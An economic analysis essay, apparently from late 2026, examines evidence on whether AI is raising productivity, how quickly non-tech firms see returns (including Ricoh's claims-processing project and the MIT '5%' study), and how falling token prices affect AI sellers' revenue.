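Building data centers also counts as output, whether or not anyone profits from using them. When productivity jumped in the third quarter of 2025, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump to heavy business investment in AI. But Goldman expected AI investment to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in 2026, because much of the equipment is imported. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that total private investment had stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, as data centers expanded and housing investment shrank. So far, the build-out doesn't resemble the broad investment boom of the 1990s.

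Workers received little of the gain. According to the first estimate, labor's share of output (pay and benefits) fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as productivity. This fits the high profits in the national accounts, but it is poor evidence about AI, since a weak job market can hold down pay on its own.

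### Studies that look for AI's contribution

*Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a March note by Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker. Walker found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity "at the economy-wide level". But among companies that had quantified AI's effect on particular tasks, the median gain was about 30%. The gains were concentrated in customer support and software development.

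The two findings are compatible. If those tasks take up 5% of all working hours and AI makes workers 30% more productive at them, the same work needs 5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.8% of hours, saving just under 1.2% of all hours. If only a fifth of the economy uses AI this way, the saving is a little over 0.2%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.1 of a percentage point a year, too little to detect in any national statistic.

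The 30% figure is probably too high for a typical user. Only a tenth of S&P 500 management teams quantified AI's effect on specific uses, and those with good results had more reason to announce them than those whose projects failed.

#### What executives say on earnings calls

To study the question, St. Louis Fed economists Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan collected about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Fed study*). The calls came from 5,198 listed American companies between 2000 and 2025. An AI model tagged the sentences about productivity and AI.

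Before ChatGPT, hardly any of executives' statements about productivity concerned AI, but by the end of 2025 about 15% did. About 95% of these AI statements described gains that executives expected rather than gains they had made, a proportion that had held steady since 2023. Executives described productivity as rising in 95% of their statements about AI's effect on it, compared with 75% of their other statements about productivity.

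The steady 95% is the most useful result, because the share of sentences about achieved gains should have risen if early projects had been raising productivity on a large scale. These sentences did become more common as AI came up more often, but by the end of 2025 they still made up less than 1% of all sentences about productivity (5% of 15%).

The study draws on earnings calls, so it can't "confirm" the lack of a measurable effect in official data, as Lichtenberg wrote that it does. Executives choose what to tell investors on those calls, and they have reasons to promise gains early and few reasons to explain in detail where the savings went. The study does show that companies still expect most of the payoff to come later. Companies that spoke well of AI had also increased their investment and research spending, a link the researchers hadn't found in 2024. These companies are therefore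 acting on their optimism, though a related San Francisco Fed study found the extra spending concentrated among the technology giants building AI infrastructure, which are sellers in Slok's argument.

Ozkan suggested that real gains might be invisible because AI makes its own products abundant and so less valuable. In Lichtenberg's account, falling prices erase the gain. They do erase the gain in revenue, but generally not the gain in productivity, because statisticians measure output by dividing revenue by the new, lower price.

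The gain is missing from the statistics only if the price index doesn't capture the fall in price, which can easily happen when quality changes or a new product has no earlier price. A company that uses AI to make its own marketing material doesn't sell that material, so its gain shows up only if it cuts hours or produces more of something else. In its August review, the Minneapolis Fed judged that downward pressure on prices from AI was possible but "not yet evident". If AI had already made a large part of the economy's output much cheaper, some of that pressure should have been visible.

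#### Evidence of an effect

Earlier St. Louis Fed research estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. That would be more than a quarter of the roughly 3.9% total growth over 2023 and 2024, or more than a fifth using the higher growth figures published in March 2026. Either would be a large share for a technology two years old. Lichtenberg called the 1.1% modest beside total growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, but it covers both years and should be compared with their combined growth.

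The estimate is close to one based on workers' own reports, which put the time saved at 1.4% of hours in November 2024. These reports show only what AI could have added to output, because workers may not have spent all the saved time working. A constant saving also raises productivity only once. For AI to keep adding to growth, the hours saved must keep increasing, but they had leveled off by August 2025.

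Slok and colleagues also reprinted a St. Louis Fed analysis that compared the time workers in each industry saved by using generative AI with the industry's productivity growth from late 2022 to mid-2025, minus its pre-pandemic trend. Industries with larger time savings tended to have faster productivity growth relative to their trend. Subtracting the trend matters because productivity in industries such as information services was growing quickly long before ChatGPT, and a simple comparison would have attributed the continuation of that growth to AI.

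This is the best evidence in the chart book that AI was already raising output, but it has two weaknesses. It covers only 18 broad industries, so a few unusual ones can produce a correlation. The differences in productivity growth are also too large for AI alone to explain. Time savings ranged from close to zero to about 3% of hours, while the chart's scale for differences in productivity growth runs from −20% to +10%. Most of that variation must have other causes, such as the uneven recovery from the pandemic, and some of them may also have affected which industries adopted AI.

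Neither side's evidence is very recent. The industry comparison ends in mid-2025, the earnings calls end in December 2025, and Walker's March note used results for the last quarter of that year, so we can learn little from them about the AI that companies were using by late 2026. In June, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed took a middle position in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). She saw "green shoots" and an early surge in productivity, but said the surge was hard to trace to AI investment and that companies said they hadn't seen the gains yet.

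### How large a gain forecasters expect

The forecasts in Slok and colleagues' chart book differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will change. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is a productivity gain of 0.07 percentage points a year for ten years, or 0.7% in total. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect a narrow range of tasks, spread slowly and lead to little reorganization. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that the yearly gain will peak at 0.1 to 0.2 points, making productivity 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3% higher by 2055.

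Martin Baily and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating a peak gain of 0.5 points if AI spreads as broadly as information technology did in the late 1990s. Antonin Bergeaud's estimate is at the top of the range, at 0.3 to 0.6 points a year, and depends mostly on business moving from ordinary firms to the leading ones. That shift matters for Slok's warning because the average firm could fall behind while the economy gains.

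The entries aren't strictly comparable because some refer to labor productivity and others to total factor productivity, which leaves out the contribution of extra equipment. The entry for Baily is also inconsistent. It gives a total gain of 5% to 10% over 10 to 15 years, but even 0.5 points a year for 15 years comes to less than 8%.

In *From AI productivity to lower debt?* (Klement, 2026), investment strategist Joachim Klement expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.1% a year, close to Acemoglu's figure, but says someone may find a far more productive use for AI in five, ten or twenty years. Forecasts like Acemoglu's are a more serious problem for AI optimists than slow adoption. Patient investors may still get their money back if the gain comes late, but waiting may bring them little if the gain is only 0.07 points a year.

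### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

When Robert Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, companies had been buying them in large numbers for years, yet productivity growth remained slow. This became known as Solow's paradox, or the productivity paradox. Growth picked up in the late 1990s, and economists have since tried to explain why a useful technology might take so long to show results. Klement cites a study by Stephan Bales of the German development bank KfW that found the same delay with steam engines and electricity.

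The productivity J-curve explains the delay partly as a problem of measurement. It works in four steps:

1. A firm buys the new technology and takes some of its staff off their normal work to redesign procedures, clean up data and train colleagues.
2. Statisticians count the hours these people work. They mostly don't count the new procedures as output, although the firm has made something that will be useful for years.
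3. Recorded output per hour therefore falls, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would.
4. When the reorganization is finished, the staff return to production and the new methods start to pay. Recorded productivity then rises faster than true efficiency.

A firm with 100 hours of work available shows how the numbers move:

| Stage | Hours in production | Hours reorganizing | Recorded output | Recorded output per hour |
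|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| During | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 |

In the middle stage, productivity appears to fall by 5%, though the firm is no less efficient. Productivity then appears to jump by almost 14%, from 0.95 to 1.08, but the new methods improve production by only 8%.

Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated the length of this curve by comparing industries in the computer era (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Computers slightly slowed productivity growth for four years. Their benefit became statistically significant only after the eighth year and peaked in year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points. Each dollar spent on computer and communications hardware required at least $1.70 for software, data and reorganization. The industries that invested the most in redesigning how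 they worked gained the most, and many of them were not the first to buy computers.

If ChatGPT's release in 2022 is comparable to the launch of the personal computer in 1981, the drag should end around 2026, clear gains should appear around 2030, and the peak should come around 2034. These dates may be too early. The same timeline would have put the personal computer's peak in 1993, but the productivity boom came in the late 1990s, and spending on reorganization took off only in the mid-1990s. Peng's timeline probably starts when an industry begins to invest heavily rather than when the product goes on sale. Lichtenberg's other yardstick, the 15 years between the personal computer's launch and the boom in national data, would put an AI boom in 2037.

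AI could also raise productivity sooner than computers did. Peng attributed the earlier delay to expensive components, applications such as the internet that became valuable only once many people used them, and slow reorganization. The first two obstacles are smaller for AI because it runs on computers and networks that companies already have, and a single accountant can use it whether or not anyone else does. Peng considered slow reorganization the largest of the three, and found that companies were investing in reorganization more slowly than in the 1990s. Kalyani noted that new technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a delay of only three to five years would be "a huge change".

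### Testing the J-curve

People often use the J-curve to defend AI against disappointing data. But the theory can fit either result, because it predicts weak productivity early on, and strong productivity can be interpreted as an early payoff. The historical examples are also selective, since they leave out technologies that had a long flat stretch and then never took off. The defense is useful only if some observation would count against it.

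The J-curve effect of unrecorded investment can hide only a small productivity gain in 2026. Goldman, using an Atlanta Fed survey, estimated AI-related spending on software, data and reorganization at roughly $280 billion that year. American GDP is more than $30 trillion, so even if GDP included none of this spending, measured output would be less than 1% too low. The effect on growth would be smaller still, because only the increase in spending from 2025 would count.

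The amount also looks small compared with hardware spending. In March, analysts expected the hyperscalers to invest $667 billion in 2026. At $1.70 of complementary spending for every dollar, that would call for more than $1.1 trillion, four times the survey figure. This is a rough comparison, because the hyperscalers serve customers worldwide and not all their spending is on AI. But if companies have hardly begun to reorganize, reorganization can't be the main reason AI's gains are missing from the data. The simpler explanation is that most companies haven't yet changed enough to produce measurable gains.

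Recent strong productivity growth also fits poorly with the J-curve theory, which predicts a drag at this stage. Other causes may have outweighed the drag, or the payoff may have come early, which would be consistent with Daly's remark about the timing of the surge. Someone who credits AI with the growth since 2023 can't also use the J-curve to explain why AI's effect hasn't appeared.

A few more weak years in the national figures would prove little, because a gain of 0.6 points is hard to detect there. Comparisons between industries could settle sooner whether the J-curve applies to AI. If it does, the industries that spent the most on reorganization relative to hardware in the mid-2020s should be pulling ahead of similar ones by about 2030. If they haven't pulled ahead by 2034, when the effect should be near its peak, the theory will have failed for AI. It would also count against the theory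 if companies finished reorganizing and their recorded productivity didn't recover, since that would mean the hours spent reorganizing had gone into changes of little value.

Even if the J-curve is correct, it offers investors little reassurance. Slok's bad case for share prices was a payoff that takes five years, or until 2031 counting from June 2026. Peng estimates that the first clear gains will come in about 2031 and the largest in about 2034.

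## Why returns on AI projects come slowly outside technology

Slok says AI has yet to pay off outside technology because companies need time to rebuild their processes and settle how AI may use their data. He expects the longest delays in sectors that are heavily regulated or rely on heavy equipment. Evidence from individual companies confirms that reorganizing takes much of the time and money, but it supports his list of slow sectors less strongly. The best-documented project seems to have earned back its cost within about two years, not five.

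### Which sectors are slow

Some of the sectors on Slok's list are among the heaviest users of AI. In the two-week survey period ending May 3, 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used it, compared with 19.8% of all American businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Of the sectors the bureau singled out, only information, which includes software and media companies, had a higher rate, at 39.7%. Health care was also above average by early October, at 27.6% against 24.6% for all businesses, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. Education is another leader, while construction and transportation lag and manufacturing is in the lower half, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

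These figures differ more clearly between desk work and physical work than between regulated and unregulated sectors. Banks and hospitals face strict rules, but their staff spend much of the day reading and writing documents. Only about 14% of retailers used AI in May, though they face far fewer rules.

However, a business can count as an AI user after changing very little. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed a special Census survey on AI and found that 57% of the firms using it did so in three or fewer business functions. Firms used AI most commonly in sales and marketing (52% of users) and least commonly in production, distribution and sourcing. A manufacturer whose marketing staff write brochures with AI therefore counts as a user, even if nothing has changed on the factory floor. Slok could still be right about the core of these businesses,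 where most of their costs are. The survey's response rate was about 10%, so its percentages may be off if firms that use AI were more or less willing to answer than others.

AI adoption sped up in 2026. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In the spring, Bonney and colleagues had expected about 22% by the fall, based on businesses' stated plans, so businesses adopted AI a little faster than they had intended. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys among firms with at least 250 employees. These rates aren't comparable with those from before November 2025, because the Census Bureau previously asked only about AI used to produce goods or services and now asks about any business function.

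Other sources give far higher adoption rates because they count different companies. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them with the Census data. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its transaction data paid for an AI product in September. Almost nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, but that figure appears to come from Ramp's data as well. The Census figure is the best guide to the ordinary firm, and the McKinsey figure is probably more accurate for the S&P 493. That index's margins had shown no gain from AI by early 2026, so most of its companies must have been using AI for some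 time without a visible return.

### One project from purchase to profit

The project that Peter Cappelli followed at Ricoh concerned the processing of insurance claims. About 44 employees opened envelopes, worked out what was in them, sorted the documents and entered the information into the company's system. The quality was poor, staff turnover was high, and the number of claims was rising sharply. In a column for HRO Today, Cappelli described how the company automated this work. Each step added a delay or a cost:

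1. **Data.** The company had to show the system what a claim form looks like, what an appeal looks like, and so on, and had to repeat this whenever a form changed. Cappelli thinks such a tool needs millions of examples.
2. **Trial.** A language model did the job well but cost three times as much as the employees. The technology worked, and there was still no reason to use it.
3. **Redesign.** The team gave the easy part of the work to cheap AI tools and only the harder part to expensive ones. This took six people most of a year, three of them outside consultants, and about $500,000 in fees.
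4. **Operation.** AI fees came to about $200,000 a month. Employees still had to deal with missing data and illegible handwriting, and Cappelli found that problems were harder to trace when they came from AI.
5. **Profit.** The unit could now handle three times as many documents. That was worth money only because the documents were there to process.

The published accounts disagree on cost and headcount. In the July article about Slok's note, Rogelberg gave the tripled cost as the final outcome, but Fortune (2026) had reported in January that it was the result of the first trial. Fortune also reported that the staff fell from 44 to 39, whereas Cappelli wrote in his column that headcount stayed the same. Output per worker therefore rose threefold if headcount stayed the same, or about 3.4-fold if it fell to 39.

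The larger disagreement is over whether the new system saved money. Cappelli told Fortune that the monthly AI bill was higher than the old payroll for the task. Ashok Shenoy, a vice president of Ricoh USA, replied that the system cut total costs by an estimated 15% and broke even in less than a year.

Both can be right if Ricoh compared its new costs with the cost of doing the larger workload by hand. Suppose the old payroll was $120,000 a month, or about $33,000 a year per employee:

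| Way of working | Wages per month | AI fees per month | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old workload by hand, 44 staff | $120,000 | – | $120,000 |
| Triple workload by hand, 132 staff | $360,000 | – | $360,000 |
| Triple workload with AI, 39 staff | $106,000 | $200,000 | $306,000 |

The AI bill is higher than the old payroll, as Cappelli said, yet the company saves $54,000 a month, or 15%. At that rate it recovers the $500,000 in just over nine months. The payroll figure is an assumption chosen to produce the 15% saving, but the resulting break-even time also fits Shenoy's account.

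Without the extra documents, the project would probably have lost money. Even if the AI fees had fallen to a third along with the workload, Ricoh would have had to cut its staff from 44 to 19 just to match its old costs. This matters for Slok's argument because many companies outside technology don't have three times as much work waiting. For them, AI that makes staff more productive raises profit only if they cut jobs, cancel outside contracts or find new customers.

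Ricoh took most of a year to build the system and, by its own account, less than a year to earn the money back. That is much longer than Slok's "five months" but well short of his five years. Later projects may go faster. Jacobson and Fulek (2026), who work at Ricoh, wrote that a reusable framework had cut the setup time for new document-processing customers from weeks to days and engineering hours per deployment by over 90%. Their post promotes the Amazon software behind the framework, and it compares the framework with Ricoh's earlier setups, not with manual work. Still, the savings suggest that much of the first project's cost came from learning how to do it.

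Ricoh's success doesn't show how often such projects succeed. Neither do Cappelli's other cases, at Mastercard, Royal Bank of Scotland and the manufacturer Jabil, because they were all successes too. Ricoh's business also includes processing documents, so it knows more about automating that work than a hospital or a utility would. And the project covered only one clerical task. To raise its overall margin, a company would have to repeat the exercise in hundreds of units, many of which do work that is harder to check than sorting envelopes.

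### The study behind the "5%"

The claim that only 5% of companies profit from their AI pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA at MIT. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They counted a custom or task-specific tool as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

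By that standard, 5% of organizations had succeeded. But only 20% had run a pilot of such a tool, so about a quarter of those that tried one succeeded, and most of the other 95% never ran a pilot. The report's summary leaves out this distinction and states that 95% of organizations were "getting zero return". General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, with 50% of organizations piloting them and 40% putting them into use.

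The sample is also small. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations, 5% is two or three of them. The researchers call the figures only "directionally accurate", since they come from interviews and not company accounts. Large companies needed nine months or more to get from pilot to full use, but the research lasted six, so a pilot that was going well in June 2025 could still count as a failure. Finally, Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends agents that learn and names NANDA among the frameworks that will help companies succeed.

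Press coverage made the result harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) described the 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a stricter test than the report's, and gave different sample sizes.

Challapally and colleagues saw clear signs of structural change only in technology and media, and almost no adoption in energy and materials, which fits Slok's ranking. But they disagree with him about the cause. They thought the main barrier was tools that didn't remember context or learn from corrections, rather than regulation. Data governance still mattered to some buyers, one of whom said he couldn't risk client data mixing with another company's model.

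The successful companies often saved money by ending outside contracts. Some saved $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing, and financial firms saved $1 million on outsourced risk checks. Canceling a contract lowers costs at once, but saving a salaried employee an hour doesn't, because the company still pays for that hour.

### What happens to the time saved

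Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 workers in 14 markets, shows how large that gap may be. Only about a third of them were frontline employees, BCG's term for office workers who manage nobody, though Rogelberg described them all that way. Among the frontline employees who used AI regularly, 42% reported saving at least a full workday a week. Two-thirds got little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and 58% didn't put it into more strategic work.

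If these reports are accurate, about 31% of all frontline employees saved a day or more a week, since 74% used AI regularly. A day is a fifth of the working week, so they saved at least 6% of all frontline hours, several times the 1.7% in Slok's chart book for American workers in August 2025. BCG surveyed office staff at companies with revenue above $100 million, which explains some of the difference, and people may overestimate the time they save. The 58% doesn't measure waste, because an employee who uses a free hour to process more claims has done something useful, even if it isn't strategic.

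For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percent a year. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it is far from Slok's "hockey-stick".

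Companies that reorganize seem to get more out of AI. In BCG's survey, 67% of workers at companies that were redesigning processes or building new products with AI reported measurable business improvement, compared with 43% at those that had only handed out tools. But BCG sells advice on reorganization. Well-managed companies may also be better at both reorganizing and everything else. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data, similarly reports that firms using AI more broadly performed better commercially, but successful firms can also afford to experiment more.

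Some evidence suggests gains in a sector that Slok considers slow. According to TechInformed, an Atlanta Fed working paper from March found productivity gains that varied by sector and forecast that they would strengthen in 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services.

### Ford's engineers and IBM's recruits

Ford hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from suppliers, after misjudging what AI alone could do for quality, Quartz (2026) reported. The hiring took place over three years, and Ford kept its AI, although it is often cited as a company that tried AI and went back to people. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants still inspect parts such as hose and electrical connections, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The engineers train staff, reprogram AI tools and hold weekly reviews of new designs.

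The combination seems to have worked. Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality. It is unclear how much AI contributed, and chief executive Jim Farley gave most of the credit to "old-fashioned hard work".

Ford also faces a delay unrelated to reorganization, because many of its recalls concern cars built years earlier. Recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and better inspection today reduces that cost only as newer cars replace older ones on the road. A software company, by contrast, can correct a fault in all its customers' copies at once. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, expected recalls to fall but couldn't say when.

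IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring in the United States is weaker evidence about returns outside technology, since IBM is a technology company and gave no figure for its return. According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so even IBM, which sells AI, had to rewrite them.

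### Whether better models shorten the wait

AI has improved much faster than companies have reorganized. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

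A higher success rate doesn't translate smoothly into savings. Suppose a project costs 100 when an employee does it, an AI attempt costs 5, and checking the result costs 20. If the attempt fails, the employee does the whole project anyway.

| AI's success rate | Average cost with AI first | Change from 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | 122.5 | +22.5 |
| 21% | 104 | +4 |
| 41.3% | 83.7 | −16.3 |

An eightfold improvement, from 2.5% to 21%, still leaves this company better off without AI, but the next doubling makes AI worthwhile. Adoption can therefore lag far behind capability and then rise quickly, so a survey from early 2026 may be little help in predicting what companies will do with the models available that November.

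The cost of checking also helps explain why regulated sectors might wait longer for returns. If a mistake could harm a patient or break a lending rule, checking might cost 50 instead of 20. The average cost would then be about 114 even at a success rate of 41.3%, and the company would lose money by using AI.

Better models should shorten the technical steps because they need fewer examples, can read worse handwriting and may retain corrections. Buyers in 2025 were frustrated that AI tools lost them. Better models help less with the steps that depend on people. A freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the client has already decided what to ask for and how to judge the result. Inside a company, much of the work Cappelli describes is working this out by mapping how a job is done and breaking it into tasks with the employees who do it.

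*AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) is more optimistic about this work. Messer, who builds AI products for businesses, sees companies correct poor choices in weeks instead of years. He still expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in the productivity data, compared with about fifteen for computers.

Rapid progress in AI can even delay returns by giving companies a reason to hold off. A company that spends a year and $500,000 on a system may find that next year's model does the same job with little preparation. When managers hear that AI will get cheaper and easier to train, Cappelli advises them to reply, "call me when that happens". Challapally and colleagues heard from a head of procurement who also preferred to wait, in this case until the company's existing outsourcing partner offered a version with AI.

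## Falling token prices and the revenue of AI sellers

Slok also argues that nearly free tokens could leave the hyperscalers short of revenue, no matter how much demand for computing power grows. The average price of a token fell by about half between the spring and September of 2026. AI developers' revenue grew enormously until the middle of the year, but by November spending at one large marketplace had stopped rising, even though customers there kept using more tokens. This evidence is more worrying for AI developers' profits than for demand for computing power, which was still scarce.

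### How price and volume make revenue

Token revenue is price times volume, so if the price falls by 90%, sellers need to sell ten times as many tokens to keep revenue level. In September, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the average price paid by American businesses in Ramp's data had fallen from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. To make up for that drop, sellers needed to sell about 69% more tokens (1.15 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.69).

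The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which volume rises when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is the same at every price, a 90% price cut has these effects:

| Elasticity | Volume afterwards | Revenue afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

The Jevons paradox supports the case for AI revenue only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold price cut about triples volume but reduces sellers' revenue by about two-thirds. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of a bank with $2 million approved for reviewing contracts with AI. If the vendor cuts its price tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and spends the same $2 million, so its elasticity is exactly 1.

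Elasticity probably changes as the price falls. Suppose customers have 100 possible uses for AI, worth from one cent to one dollar each in even steps, and pay for every use worth more than its price. At 80 cents they buy 20 uses and spend $16. At 50 cents they buy 50 and spend $25. At 5 cents they buy 95 and spend only $4.75. Use keeps rising as the price falls, but revenue rises at first and then drops sharply. Slok's June warning depends on such a drop, and this pattern would also explain how cheaper tokens could bring in more money for a while and less later. The example leaves out uses that nobody thinks of until AI is cheap. Dubach mentions software agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task, which could keep revenue growing at prices where it falls in the example.

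The effect of a price cut on a seller depends as much on its cause as on its size. If tokens get 90% cheaper because each chip can produce ten times as many, a seller can serve ten times the volume with the chips it already has, and both its revenue and its costs stay level. If the price falls because rivals undercut one another, the seller needs ten times the chips to earn the same revenue, so demand for computing power surges but revenue doesn't rise to pay for it. Fortune (2026) drew a similar distinction in August between cheaper tokens as a sign of real productivity gains and as a sign that AI models had become interchangeable.

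### An index of prices that Slok took for spending

In his June 12 note, Slok cited the Silicon Data LLM Token Expenditure Index, which had roughly doubled since late 2025, as a measure of total spending on language models. He called the rise "Jevons paradox in action". But the index measures the average price buyers pay, not their total spending. The footnote to Slok's chart describes it as the effective cost of using the models, "expressed as the price per million tokens".

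Because of its name, the index is easy to mistake for a measure of spending, as Slok did. Rogelberg (2026) repeated his reading in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. Despite its title, Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak* describes the index as a blended dollar rate per million tokens. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes it as a daily average price, weighted by expenditure, over more than 400 models. The index's level is enough to show that it is a price. After the 20% fall it stood at 1.62, which is plausible as the dollar price of a million tokens but impossible as a figure for the world's AI spending.

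So the average price had doubled, and Slok's chart doesn't show cheaper tokens leading to bigger bills. The average can rise while the price of every model falls, if buyers move to more expensive models. Suppose 90% of tokens come from a model that charges $1 per million and 10% from one that charges $10. The average is $1.90. If both prices halve and buyers then split their tokens evenly between the two models, the average rises to $2.75.

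This also explains how Slok could say on June 8 that tokens were getting more expensive and write four days later that they were getting cheaper. The average price paid had risen since late 2025, while the price of a given level of ability had fallen steeply since 2023. Dubach describes the same split. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the cost of completing a task at a fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. But MIT researchers found that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer.

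Total spending had also risen, though the index couldn't show it. According to a brief from the consultancy Bain, which Rogelberg also reported, token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while companies' use grew by 450%. Those figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level (0.5 × 5.5), the kind of increase Slok had meant to demonstrate. In the first months of 2026, however, customers bought more tokens and paid more for each one. That is better for sellers than the Jevons paradox, because their revenue then doesn't depend on price cuts.

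The 20% fall from the May peak was therefore a fall in the average price, and it doesn't show whether companies spent less. The price then kept falling. Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* gives a peak of about $2.07 and a level of $0.97 on August 31, a fall of 53% rather than the almost 60% in its title. Guillaud (2026), in *Tokenomics*, notes that the index had never been below a dollar, so the whole rise since its launch in December had been erased.

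### From tokenmaxxing to token-saving

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies encouraged their staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon and Meta had leaderboards that ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens. Rewarding token use encourages people to use more than their work needs.

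The bills soon led companies to cut back. Uber spent its entire AI budget for the year in four months and then, Bloomberg reported, limited each employee to $1,500 a month. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May. Microsoft canceled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In June, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, cited Microsoft's decision as evidence that even powerful technologies are subject to "the prosaic discipline of cost curves".

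Companies also turned to model routing, in which software sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Suppose a company pays $1 for each of 100 tasks on a frontier model, one of the most capable available. If a model that charges 10 cents per task can handle 80 of them, routing cuts the bill from $100 to $28. FXStreet (2026) lists routing among the new cost controls, alongside spending caps and alerts. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for employees. The share of tokens going to frontier models in Ramp's data fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

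Slok saw caps on token use as an early warning because a firm has no reason to ration tokens if each extra dollar spent on them reliably brings in more than a dollar. A cap suggests that the last tokens bought were worth less than they cost, or that the firm couldn't tell what they were worth. Either way, the firm has a reason to expand its use of AI more slowly.

But the end of tokenmaxxing is poor evidence about how useful AI is, because tokenmaxxing rewarded waste. With routing, the company in the example gets the same 100 tasks done for 72% less, and the seller's revenue from that company falls by the same 72% unless the company finds more work for AI. Token-saving is therefore a much clearer warning for companies that sell AI than for companies that use it.

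The effect on sellers' revenue depends heavily on which companies save. Ramp's July figures, cited by Guillaud, put monthly spending per employee at $11.95 for the median business and $7,400 for the top 1% of spenders. That top 1% provides about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, according to Roytburg, and it cut its spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. In roughly the same month, the average price per token fell by 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. If these companies paid about 30% less per token, they used about 29% more tokens for 10% less money, which implies a price elasticity of roughly 0.7. One month of data from a few heavy users, just after a period of wasteful use, can't establish a trend, but the start of Slok's revenue problem would look like this.

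### Chinese models and the price war

Developers can buy tokens from many companies' models through the marketplace OpenRouter, so switching between models takes little effort. According to the newsletter Mavka, Chinese models accounted for 61% of developers' use there and cost a tenth to a twentieth as much as American frontier models. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* explains that developers were moving easy and medium-difficulty work to cheap models with downloadable weights, many from Chinese labs.

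At such prices, a large share of tokens brings in only a small share of spending. If the other 39% of tokens cost 10 to 20 times as much, the Chinese models' 61% would account for only 7% to 14% of spending. Dubach reports a similar pattern in large companies, where open-weight models handle 19% of tokens but account for 4% of spending. Among ordinary businesses on Ramp's platform, only 3.6% used open or Chinese models.

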